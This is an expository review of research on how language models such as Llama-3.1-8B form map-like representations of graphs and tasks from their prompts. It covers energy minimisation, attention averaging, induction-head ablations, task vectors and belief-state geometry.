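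At layer 21, the ordinary week still occupied the first two principal components, which capture the most variance, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions nevertheless came to follow the new ring. At first, the model continued the pairs according to the ordinary week, but this tendency dropped sharply after a few examples and then faded slowly as the context grew.

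The picture of the new ring is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circle of seven days can contain finer waves, as the circle of months does. In the wave with two cycles a week, Monday's nearest neighbours are Thursday and Friday. The third and fourth components could therefore show a ring of non-adjacent days even if the model had learned nothing from the prompt, and this ring would match the prompt's for some shuffles. Park and colleagues' other measurements help to rule out this explanation, because neighbours on the new ring moved closer together in these two components as the prompt grew.

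*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested two new structures against each other by placing the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring. Each prompt alternated between stretches of walks on the two graphs. When the mixture was equal, Llama-3.1-8B represented both shapes at once, in perpendicular directions. The evidence is mainly visual. The paper's numerical measure should have fallen as the ring formed in ring-only prompts, but it went from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

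### Dirichlet energy and slow modes

Park and colleagues measure how well representations fit a graph with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where h(i) is the average representation of word i and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours in the graph. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. Their hypothesis is that the model implicitly minimises this energy as it reads the prompt.

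Giving every word the same representation would reduce the energy to zero, but the result would contain no information about the graph. We can find more useful solutions by working with one coordinate at a time, giving each word a number and requiring the squares of the numbers to add up to 1. The pattern with the lowest energy gives every word the same number. Each later pattern has the lowest energy among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These patterns are the graph's eigenmodes. The low-energy ones are called slow modes because they change little between neighbours.

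On a ring, the patterns are the same sines and cosines that describe the months. For 10 words, a wave with one cycle around the ring has energy 0.38, and waves with two, three, four and five cycles have energies 1.38, 2.62, 3.62 and 4. The lowest-energy patterns after the constant one are therefore the sine and cosine with one cycle, which together form a circle.

On the 4 by 4 grid, one of the two slowest patterns changes only from left to right and the other only from top to bottom. Before scaling, each takes the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so plotting one pattern against the other recovers the grid. Researchers have long used this method, called spectral embedding, to draw graphs.

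Park and colleagues prove that representations with minimal energy would produce these drawings. To exclude the solution in which all words coincide, they require the representations to have at least a certain strength in each of several perpendicular directions, with a different minimum for each. The energy then splits into

E = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ),

where uₖ is the k-th strongest pattern across the words and σₖ is its strength. Minimising E reduces every strength to its minimum. It also assigns the lowest-energy pattern to the largest strength, the next-lowest to the second largest, and so on. The strongest pattern is therefore the constant one, which disappears when principal component analysis subtracts the average. The first two principal components are then the two slowest non-constant modes, which is the spectral embedding.

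Llama's first two components closely matched the slow modes for the grid, with cosine similarities of 0.95, and for the ring, with 0.94 and 0.93. The similarities for the hexagonal lattice were only about 0.75. The researchers used layer 10 for the ring because the ring was visible there.

Any process that suppresses the fast modes would produce the same geometry, so the theorem does not show that the model minimises energy. For example, the months form a circle in word embeddings because of the statistics of the training text, without any graph or energy minimisation.

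### Averaging instead of minimising

Two of the same researchers later argued, in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), that the fall in energy is a side effect. Their argument starts from attention, which replaces a token's representation with a weighted average over earlier tokens. If a word's attention goes partly to its own earlier occurrences and partly to those of its neighbours in the graph, each layer averages the word with its neighbours, which weakens fast modes much more than slow ones.

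On the 10-word ring, averaging quickly weakens the waves with more cycles. If half the weight goes to the word itself and a quarter to each neighbour, then after five rounds the wave with one cycle keeps 61 per cent of its amplitude, the wave with two keeps 12 per cent and the wave with three keeps 0.5 per cent. The words' original meanings also fade, because they are unrelated to the graph and much of their variation therefore lies in its fast modes.

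This account also explains why the energy falls but does not reach zero, even though a model that only minimised energy could easily reach zero. Yang and colleagues rescaled Llama-3.1-8B's representations to the same overall size at every layer and measured each mode's energy separately. The total energy fell across the layers, while the energy in the slowest modes rose.

Park and colleagues noticed that the model's grid is wider in the middle than at the edges, and attributed this to the walk visiting the four inner words more often, on average twice as often as a corner word. Yang and colleagues argue that frequency matters because attention gives common words more weight in its averages, so the model in effect learns a reweighted graph. Some of the distortion would occur even without this, because in the spectral embedding each outer column is only 71 per cent as far from its neighbour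 as the two middle columns are from each other.

The proof assumes the attention pattern rather than deriving it from training. Yang and colleagues assume four kinds of connection: to the same word, to its neighbours, to all words equally, and to the first token. In their measurements, these make up more than 70 per cent of the model's attention connections. Their simplified transformer also leaves out several standard parts, including the residual connections that carry a token's representation forward unchanged.

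### When accuracy rises

In all the models and graphs that Park and colleagues tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They take this as evidence that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions. But the same order would also occur if the geometry and the accuracy both depended on prompt length and the geometry needed less context.

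A model could also succeed without any map, by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues calculated how accurate such copying would be. If the prompt consisted of l random draws from n words, the chance that the current word had already appeared would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

For a model that must see a word twice before it can copy, they subtract the chance of exactly one appearance, (l/n)((n − 1)/n)^(l−1). On a ring of 50 words, the first formula gives 64 per cent after 50 tokens and 98 per cent after 200, while the second gives 26 and 91 per cent.

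Llama's accuracy matched neither curve. It rose slowly with the logarithm of the prompt's length, then suddenly much faster. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces this rise on the 4 by 4 grid, where accuracy reached about 90 per cent after 1,000 tokens, but attributes the rise to a known copying mechanism. On hexagonal lattices, accuracy was generally below both of Park and colleagues' copying curves.

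These comparisons rule out a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples, but not one that copies unreliably and improves with repetition. The formulas also treat the words as independent draws, whereas a walk tends to stay in one part of a grid and takes longer to reach the rest. They are not upper limits either, because going straight back to the previous word is always a valid step on a walk, and a model can use that rule without any memory of earlier visits. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about its own copying baselines for the grid task, which mark when copying becomes possible and do not limit how well a model can learn the graph.

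### The percolation analogy

Park and colleagues located the change from slow to fast improvement by fitting two straight lines to each accuracy curve and finding where they met. Larger grids needed more context to reach this point. The required context followed a power law, so each doubling of the grid size multiplied it by a constant factor. But the grids had between 25 and 144 words, less than a sixfold range, and many other curves would look much like a power law over that range.

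The researchers suggest an analogy with bond percolation to explain the sudden change. In this problem from physics and network theory, links are added at random between isolated nodes. At first the links form many small clusters, but beyond a critical number of links, one large cluster quickly grows to include much of the network. In graph tracing, the prompt would supply the links.

The connection with geometry comes from the slow modes. If the known links form two separate clusters, a pattern that is constant within each cluster but differs between them has zero energy, because no link joins words with different values. The leading principal components would then show only which cluster each word belongs to. A map of the whole graph could appear only once most of the words were connected.

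Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small enough for finite size to blur any transition, and they say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. The grid is also a poor fit for percolation, because the links a single walk follows always form one connected cluster. Separate clusters could arise only if the model failed to register some links, perhaps because each link has to appear several times. The ring fits better, since its prompts consist of random pairs from anywhere on the graph.

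### Moving a word on the map

The last experiment tested whether the principal components affect the model's predictions. Park and colleagues took the representation of the prompt's final word and replaced its coordinates along the first two or three components with another word's average coordinates. If these components record the model's current position, the model should then predict neighbours of that other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of these neighbours, over 1,000 prompts and all possible target words.

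| Change to the representation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

Two components of Llama's 4,096-dimensional representations therefore have a large effect on the prediction. However, the third component adds a good deal to this effect even on the ring and the grid, where the first two already give the complete map. Park and colleagues regard the test as preliminary and conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

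Removing the map has a smaller effect. When jackransome deleted three dimensions that contained most of the map for a fixed arrangement of words, accuracy on the grid fell from 89 to 70 per cent. Deleting three random dimensions made no difference.

It is also unclear whether the edit changes information about the layout of the grid or only about which word is current. Each word has its own place on the map, so moving the representation of "apple" to the coordinates of "sun" may only make later layers process the current word as "sun". The model could then recall the words that followed "sun" in the prompt. A stricter test would use links absent from the prompt, because a model could predict those from a map but not by copying.

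## Whether the geometry built from a prompt does any work

In graph tracing, a model can give a valid next word by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Arditi, who wrote the ICLR blog post on induction circuits, argues that Llama-3.1-8B works this way and that its map of the grid is a by-product of the copying, which the model doesn't need to predict the next word. In the ICLR abstract, Arditi writes more cautiously that the reorganisation "may be a byproduct" of these circuits.

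### Two kinds of attention head

An induction circuit combines previous-token heads with induction heads. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the representation of the next one. If a walk goes from "apple" to "bird", the representation of "bird" then includes a record that "apple" came just before it. When the walk returns to "apple", an induction head matches the current word with this record, attends to "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. Induction heads therefore depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, also notes.

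Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so the model can predict a valid next step by copying any word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. As the prompt grows, it contains several successors for each word, and the model can divide its probability among them. The model can do both without inferring that the words form a grid.

### Removing the heads

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B a random sequence of 32 tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head's induction score is its average attention, during the repeat, to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. Its previous-token score is its average attention to the token immediately before the current one. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both scores, set the outputs of the top heads to zero, and measured accuracy on the 4 by 4 grid over 16 walks.

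| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

Choosing one of the 16 words at random would score about 19 per cent, so both kinds of head account for much of the model's accuracy. The grid was still visible in the first two principal components without the top 32 induction heads, but it lost its shape without the top 32 previous-token heads.

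The strongest evidence for the objection is that the model lost more than half of its accuracy while its grid stayed intact, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. However, the same thing would happen if the induction heads were the part of the model that uses the grid. The loss of the previous-token heads is harder to interpret because it damages both the grid and the copying, and either could explain the drop in accuracy.

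Without the top induction heads, accuracy also kept rising as the prompt grew, but it levelled off without the previous-token heads. The model must therefore still learn from the prompt through something outside the top 32 induction heads, possibly weaker induction heads or a mechanism that uses the map. The random heads are also an imperfect control because many of them may contribute little to any prediction.

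### How averaging draws a map

Previous-token heads could produce the map as well as support the copying. In a walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. If a previous-token head adds the vector of the preceding word to the current one, each occurrence of "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and one neighbour. Researchers average over a word's occurrences before they plot it, and each neighbour comes before "apple" about equally often. The average for word i is then

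ẽ(i) = e(i) + the mean of e(j) over the neighbours j of i,

where e(i) is the word's original vector. Arditi assigned random vectors with 4,096 entries to the 16 words and applied this step once. The first two principal components showed no structure before the step and a clear 4 by 4 grid after it.

A ring of 10 words shows why this works. Each word has two neighbours, so

ẽ(i) = e(i) + ½e(i − 1) + ½e(i + 1).

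Apply this to a wave with k cycles around the ring, cos(2πki/10). The two neighbouring values add up to 2 cos(2πk/10) cos(2πki/10), so the step returns the same wave multiplied by 1 + cos(2πk/10). Random vectors contain every wave in equal strength on average. The variance of each wave grows with the square of its multiplier, which gives these expected shares after centring:

| Cycles around the ring | Multiplier | Share of variance before | Share of variance after |
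|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 22% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

The sine and cosine with one cycle become the first two principal components, and together they form the ring. On the 4 by 4 grid, the same calculation gives the first two components 37 per cent of the variance, up from 13 per cent. The effect is weaker for Park and colleagues' ring because their prompts consisted of random pairs, so only the second word of each pair directly follows a neighbour. The multiplier becomes 1 + ½cos(2πk/10), and the first two components account for 44 per cent of the variance.

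A plot of the ring can also suggest more structure than the vectors contain. After one step, a mixed vector has an expected inner product of 1.5 with itself, 1 with its neighbours, 0.25 with words two steps away and 0 with all others. The full vectors therefore don't distinguish words three steps apart from words five steps apart, but the plot shows them at different distances because it keeps only the smoothest pair of waves.

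Mixing ranks the waves in the same order as energy minimisation, the explanation that Park and colleagues proposed. On the ring, a wave with Dirichlet energy E has a multiplier of exactly 2 − E/2, so waves with lower energy always come out stronger. Both explanations predict a ring in the first two components, so plotting these components cannot distinguish them. Measuring a fall in energy cannot distinguish them either, because one round of mixing in this example lowers the energy, relative to the total variance, by 59 per cent, although nothing in the procedure minimises it.

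Individual occurrences give more direct evidence for mixing. Arditi plotted each of the last 200 representations in a walk without averaging them by word. The representation of "math" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math" when it came after "plane", and between those for "egg" and "math" when it came after "egg". If the representations encoded only the walk's current position on the grid, all occurrences of "math" should lie in the same place.

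### Why the grid appears late

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves out much of what a real attention head does. A real head multiplies the previous word's representation by a matrix before adding it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix can preserve at most 128 of the representation's 4,096 dimensions, so the head cannot add an exact copy.

This simplification matters because the map depends on the copy overlapping with the original vectors. If the head instead moves the copy into unrelated directions, the variance of the wave with k cycles around the ring is proportional to 1 + w cos²(2πk/10), where w measures the strength of the copy. The strongest wave is then the one with five cycles, which alternates between neighbouring words, and the waves with one and four cycles are equally strong. The first two components would therefore no longer show a ring. Mixing can explain the map only if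 the heads, or the layers after them, produce enough overlap, and Arditi did not measure this.

The timing is another problem, because previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many hundreds of tokens. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens, so the delay cannot be due to having more occurrences to average. The individual representations must change as the prompt gets longer.

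Yang and colleagues offer an explanation in their theory of repeated averaging. They assume that attention from a word spreads over earlier occurrences of its neighbours in proportion to how often they occur. These frequencies fluctuate early in a walk and stabilise as it continues. They prove that the representation at position t differs from a fixed vector for its word by at most a constant divided by √t. This bound shrinks by a factor of 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 tokens.

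Each layer then averages again, which weakens the fast modes relative to the slow ones. In the ring example, a second round of mixing raises the first pair's share from 60 to 77 per cent. The theory therefore predicts a clearer map in longer prompts and deeper layers, and Park and colleagues observed both. The proof assumes that prompt length and the number of layers grow without limit, and that the nonlinear parts of each layer don't amplify the fast modes too much.

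However, the theory does not fit easily with Arditi's ablations. Yang and colleagues describe their assumed attention patterns as a generalisation of induction heads, but the grid remained after Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads. The grid did depend on the previous-token heads, but these put nearly all their attention on a single word, so they don't satisfy the theory's definition.

The two accounts could still be compatible. Previous-token heads might copy one neighbour into each occurrence of a word, and heads in later layers might then average over that word's earlier occurrences. A longer prompt would give the later heads more occurrences to average, which would explain the delay. Testing this would require removing heads that attend to repeated words, a group Arditi did not examine separately.

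Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would tolerate noise in the walk. They replaced 1 per cent of the steps with jumps to random words and found that, with enough context, Llama's predictions contained no invalid steps. This result supports their theory but does not favour it over copying. A random jump from "apple" to a particular distant word will rarely happen twice, so a model that copies the most common successor would not predict it either.

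### Tasks that copying cannot solve

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the map for anything other than continuing the walk. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it causally affects the model's response there, and inert if it does not. So a map could help a model continue a walk and still be inert when the model answers a question about the same graph.

They used the same graphs and models as when they reproduced the map. All four models were instruction-tuned and open-weight, and three were versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each model and graph, they chose the prompt length at which distances between the representations best matched distances on the graph, so a poor map should not be the reason for a failure.

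The first experiment varied only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and asked for the next word, so several formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. Across 1,000 random placements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second. The map was about equally accurate in both, if anything slightly better in the second. Longer walks of 1,500 words did not help.

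Copying would produce this pattern. An induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and in the second version the current token is no longer a word from the walk. But the model may also have had trouble finding the last word or following an unusual instruction, either of which would lower its score even if it could use the map.

The second experiment, adaptive world modelling, requires more knowledge of the graph. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, such as matching each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. Some rules moved one step and others two, and on the 5 by 5 grid a further rule moved two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten example pairs.

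The models did poorly overall. They reached about 40 per cent on the 4 by 4 grid with both the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, a model could score 33 per cent by randomly picking a word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk. The same strategy would give 52 to 53 per cent on the lines.

The 40 per cent score on the two-step rule is harder to explain by adjacency, since the words in a two-step pair are never next to each other in the walk, but it is still weak evidence that the models used the map. The 4 by 4 grid has only eight such pairs, which use each of the 16 words once, and the prompt showed six of them. A model that ruled out those 12 words and the new word itself would have three left to choose from, and so a 33 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

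The rules were not too difficult. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4 by 4 grid. Showing three shorter walks with worked examples before the question did not solve the problem. The map was less accurate in the examples than in the walk. Mixing would explain this, because the tokens before each word in the examples are no longer a random sample of its neighbours.

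The researchers also tested four commercial reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at naming a valid next word. With the hidden rules, some models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models performed almost perfectly when they had the coordinates. They usually recognised that a walk came from a grid of the right size, but this test was lenient because they didn't have to place any words. Telling the models the size of the grid and explaining that the rule related positions improved their scores, but didn't make them perfect.

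Lepori and colleagues could not inspect the internal representations of these commercial models, so a failure could mean that the model had no map or that it had one it could not use. Newer models may do better.

### Present, readable and used

The claim that a model has a map can mean three things. The weakest is that the map is present, meaning that distances between representations match distances on the graph. The evidence for this is strong. Arditi, jackransome, Kowalyshyn et al., and Lepori et al. have all reproduced the effect, and it appears in several model families.

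A map is readable if a fixed procedure can recover the graph from representations that researchers did not use to develop it. Matsutani and colleagues showed that their map was readable by using a linear transformation to pick out neighbours in held-out prompts. But the mixed random vectors are readable too. On the ring, the expected cosine similarity is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and zero for the rest. A researcher could easily recover the links from these similarities, even though no model used the vectors.

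The strongest claim is that the model uses the map, so changing a word's position on it would change the predictions accordingly. Only an intervention can test this. Several researchers have tried one, but copying could also explain their results.

Jackransome deleted three dimensions that contained most of the map, which lowered accuracy by 20 points. Removing 32 "copy heads", attention heads that seem to be Arditi's previous-token heads, instead reduced accuracy to 28 per cent. Deleting those three dimensions as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to chance. Jackransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model. However, the deleted dimensions also help to identify the current word, so without them the model might copy the wrong successors.

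Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one walk followed a grid and the other a ring, but both ended at the same word. They then copied the whole representation of that final word from one prompt into the other. At layer 16, this moved the model's preference 60 per cent of the way towards the word's neighbours on the source prompt's graph, and at layer 30, 99 per cent of the way. By layer 26, the model also favoured neighbours whose link with the final word had not appeared in the receiving prompt.

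The researchers take this as evidence against pure copying, but the transplanted representation came from a prompt where those links could appear. An induction head could have copied the successors in that prompt before the transplant. This is especially likely for transplants at late layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, past a certain depth, the directions of representations reflect the model's next-token predictions, and interventions on them can control the predicted token. A transplant at layer 30 may therefore mainly transfer a prediction the model had already made.

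In a more limited intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues added a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring representations, to the representation of the final word. At the largest strength they tried, it moved the preference 45 per cent of the way, compared with 2 per cent for a random vector of the same size. The model seems to carry a usable signal about which graph it is following. But the vector had much less effect on links missing from the prompt. Such a signal also need not include the positions of individual words.

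They also argue that copying cannot explain why the model learned the ring from less context than the grid, but it might. A walk on a ring returns to recent words more often. After two steps, it is back where it started half the time, compared with a third of the time on the 4 by 4 grid, so a model that copies would get useful examples sooner.

Maps can also form without a walk. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated a new order directly in the prompt, such as a week that begins with Wednesday and Monday. In the largest Gemma model they tested (31 billion parameters), distances between the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and almost none with the ordinary week. Mixing over many visits cannot explain this map, because the prompt contained no walk. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in most of the graph-tracing experiments, did not form such a map.

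In the larger models, replacing one day's activation with another's made the model answer with the replacement day's successor. David and Fomin conclude that the models use the map. But a model that looked up each day in the stated list would give the same answer, because the replacement would also change which day it looked up.

To show that a model uses the map, an intervention would have to change a word's position on the map without changing which word is represented. The experiment would also have to test a prediction that the model could not make by copying from the prompt. Suppose "apple" and "sun" are neighbours on a grid, but the prompt leaves out every step between them. After "apple", a model that uses the map should still give a higher probability to "sun" than to "rock", an equally common word from a distant part of the grid.

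The researchers would then swap the map coordinates of "sun" and "rock" wherever the two words occur, without changing the rest of the words' representations. They would need to estimate the coordinates from other walks with the same placement of words, because jackransome found that the map's dimensions change with the placement. After the swap, the model should still copy the usual successors of "sun" and "rock", which would confirm that it had not confused the two words. Edits of the same size in other directions should have little effect.

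If the prediction after "apple" then shifted from "sun" to "rock", the model would be using the map. If the model predicted the missing link but the exchange did not change its prediction, it would be inferring the link in some other way. If it could not predict missing links, copying would be enough to explain its success at graph tracing.

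## How geometry forms for inputs unlike the training data

A general theory of representation geometry should predict the map a model forms from a prompt, whether or not the model uses it, but theories based on the training data cannot. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, for example, the position of "apple" depends on how often it occurs near each of the other words in the corpus, and the prompt does not change these counts. The theory therefore predicts the same geometry for all of the about 21 trillion ways to place 16 words on a 4 by 4 grid.

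The theory makes no prediction for a new task, such as a rule that someone invents in a prompt, because the task is not a word and so has no row in the co-occurrence table. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) makes the more general point that learning representations from prediction depends partly on how well the training data covers the relevant tokens and contexts.

A model might form geometry for inputs unlike its training data in two main ways. It might reuse its trained geometry by representing a new task as a mixture of tasks it has already learned, or it might compute new geometry from the statistics of the prompt, such as how often one word follows another. Small transformers appear to do both.

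### Mixtures of known tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks the training data contained. They used three main kinds of sequence:

- **Dice.** Each sequence records the rolls of a loaded six-sided die. The task is the die's six probabilities.
- **Regression.** Each sequence alternates between lists of six numbers and noisy weighted sums of those numbers. The task is the set of weights.
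- **Markov chains.** Each sequence contains six possible tokens, and the next token depends on the current one. The task is the table of probabilities for each step.

The model never receives the task directly and has to infer it from the sequence. To find out how it does this, Yan and colleagues computed a task vector θₖ for each training task k. This is the average representation after a long sequence from that task, minus the average over all tasks. If the model combines known tasks, its representation should be approximately

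h = μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν,

where μ is the overall average at that position, ν depends only on the current token, and the weights βₖ are non-negative and add up to 1.

In the mode of inference called Bayesian task retrieval, βₖ is the probability that task k produced the sequence so far. With three training tasks, the measured weights closely followed these probabilities in all three experiments. The formula fitted well in most layers, although its R² levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov chain model.

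The weights also affect the model's output. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. The mismatch between the predictions and this mixture, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains.

### A die that no mixture can describe

Suppose the training data contain rolls of only three dice, biased towards 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each die lands on the face it is biased towards half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, so any mixture of these dice gives a 6 a probability of 0.1. Now suppose a new die is biased towards 6, and 100 rolls of it produce 50 sixes and ten of each other face.

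A model that only retrieves dice from its training data will still give a 6 a probability of 0.1. A model can instead allow for every possible die, which Yan and colleagues call extrapolative task learning. If all dice are equally likely beforehand, the best predicted probability for a face that has come up n times in t rolls is (n + 1)/(t + 6).

| Face | True probability | Mixture of known dice | Extrapolation |
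|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 (each) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 4 or 5 (each) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

To extrapolate, the model needs only counts from the prompt. For Markov chains, these are counts of how often each token follows each other token. Karkada and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model might count co-occurrences within its prompt.

One experiment tested when a model learns to extrapolate. Three common tasks made up nine tenths of the training data, and up to 1,024 rare tasks made up the rest. The model's predictions for new tasks were closer to retrieval when there were few rare tasks, and closer to extrapolation when there were many and the model had trained enough.

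The cause seems to be the amount of data for each rare task. Adding more rare tasks left less data for each one, and when the researchers kept the amount per task constant, the model did not switch to a general method within the range they could test. Making the model wider only delayed the switch. A model seems to memorise tasks that recur often enough and to learn a general method otherwise. In this case, a statistic of the training data predicts which method a model uses on new inputs, but not the detailed geometry.

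### Counting the dimensions

Yan and colleagues also prove that a model cannot extrapolate accurately if its representations stay too close to the known task vectors. Three task vectors that add up to zero lie in a two-dimensional plane. A die has six probabilities that add up to 1, so five of them can vary independently. To predict every possible die, the model needs representations that vary in five independent ways, which is more than a plane allows.

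A model could try to get around this by packing very different dice close together in the plane. Its predictions would then have to change abruptly with tiny changes in the representation. The theorem limits how quickly they can change, and concludes that, for some new task, the distance from the task-vector subspace is at least

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1).

Here k is the dimension of the subspace and d is the number of independent ways the correct predictions vary between similar new tasks. The largest prediction error is δ, L limits how quickly the predictions can change, and C limits how far apart the representations can be. The constant c reflects how much the correct predictions differ between new tasks. If k is 2, the last term falls from C/4.7 to C/1,023 as d rises from 5 to 20.

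This simplified bound gives no information about the dice. Because of how the constants are related, the first term cannot exceed C/8, so the bound is positive only if d is more than about 3.2 times k. For the dice, d is 2.5 times k. The stronger inequality from which the bound follows does cover the dice, provided the predictions are accurate enough. The proof applies only to tasks with a finite set of outputs, so it excludes regression.

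### Outside the plane

The theorem requires the representations of some new tasks to leave the plane, but it does not determine their direction. In the experiments, these representations became nearly perpendicular to the plane as the number of rare tasks grew. This is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in the model's 128 dimensions has, on average, only 1.6 per cent of its squared length in any given plane. However, the representations' overlap with the plane was high early in training and fell to about this chance level only as the model learned to extrapolate.

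The researchers then removed parts of the representations. The table shows how much of the benefit from context the model lost, averaged over middle layers. A value above 100 means the model did worse than it would have without context.

| Experiment | Part removed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task-vector plane | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Selected perpendicular directions | 4% | 96% |
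| Regression | Task-vector plane | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Selected perpendicular directions | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | Task-vector plane | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Selected perpendicular directions | 2% | 100% |

Removing the same number of random perpendicular directions reduced the model's performance by at most 3 per cent. Yan and colleagues had searched for directions that mattered for the rare training tasks, so it is not very surprising that removing those directions did harm. It is more informative that the common tasks were almost unaffected. A linear probe could also read the relevant statistics of the context, such as the counts of each face, from the selected directions.

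Because the same directions serve both rare and new tasks, the distinction between reusing old geometry and computing new geometry is not entirely clear. For example, a model trained on a thousand dice may learn a coordinate system for dice in general. It could then use the counts in a prompt to place a new die at a point in this learned system that no training die occupied.

The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translating a word into French or giving its opposite. As the prompt provided more examples, the representations moved towards the vector for the correct task. When the researchers changed the tasks by applying an unnatural transformation to the words or answers, the representations stayed nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors in every model except Gemma-3-4B. The researchers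 did not intervene on these models, so the results do not show that the perpendicular part contains the new rule.

Task vectors also fail to describe some tasks. In a fourth experiment, the researchers hid a balanced string of brackets among random tokens. Predicting the next bracket requires information from arbitrarily far back, and the model represented the whole string of brackets so far, which no fixed task vector could contain. This string explained all but about 3 per cent of the variation in the representations, while a running count of open brackets left 58 to 84 per cent unexplained.

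### Shapes that theory predicts in advance

A stronger test is to predict the shape before looking inside a pretrained model. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with hidden Markov processes in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Earlier work had studied transformers trained on such processes. According to Shai and colleagues, the process alone determines how an optimal predictor's belief states are arranged, so the prediction requires no statistics from the model's original training data.

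Balcells and colleagues tested six open-weight models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, using either F, Q and V or just F and Q. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. In the last 5,000 tokens, linear probes recovered the predicted belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 for every combination of model and process.

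These high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a large representation contains a lot of information about recent tokens, and recent tokens largely determine the belief state. Even on sequences of independent random letters, probes recovered a surprising amount of the belief state that the last few letters would imply. The improvement over this baseline is a more relevant measure. For most processes, probes did better on the real sequences than on random letters, and the size of the improvement correlated with the theoretical prediction (0.59 to 0.86).

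For two of the four families of processes, the models' representations predicted the belief states better than the correct next-token probabilities did, so they must contain more than those probabilities. For a third family, they did so in only about half the cases. In the fourth, Mess3, next-token probabilities completely determine the belief state, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two the models represent.

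The models also seem to use this information. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the last ten tokens, the output moved towards the predictions implied by the new state. Inserting a random belief state did not produce those predictions. However, each belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and it is unclear whether the rest of the state affects later predictions.

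This is the best evidence so far that a theory can predict geometry for an unfamiliar prompt. But the prediction is conditional, because the researchers chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally. The theory specifies the belief states a good predictor needs, but does not predict which processes a particular model will learn or how many tokens it will need. As in earlier work on belief states, the experiments do not test the shape's proportions.

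### Grids that the prompt never shows

In graph tracing, the model sees the name of every node that the walk visits. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues made the structure harder to find by using 64 words to represent a 4 by 4 grid. Each of the 16 positions had a category, such as animals or food, and four words from that category. At each step of the walk, the prompt showed one of the current position's four words, chosen at random. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, therefore had to infer the grid from words that only indicated positions on it.

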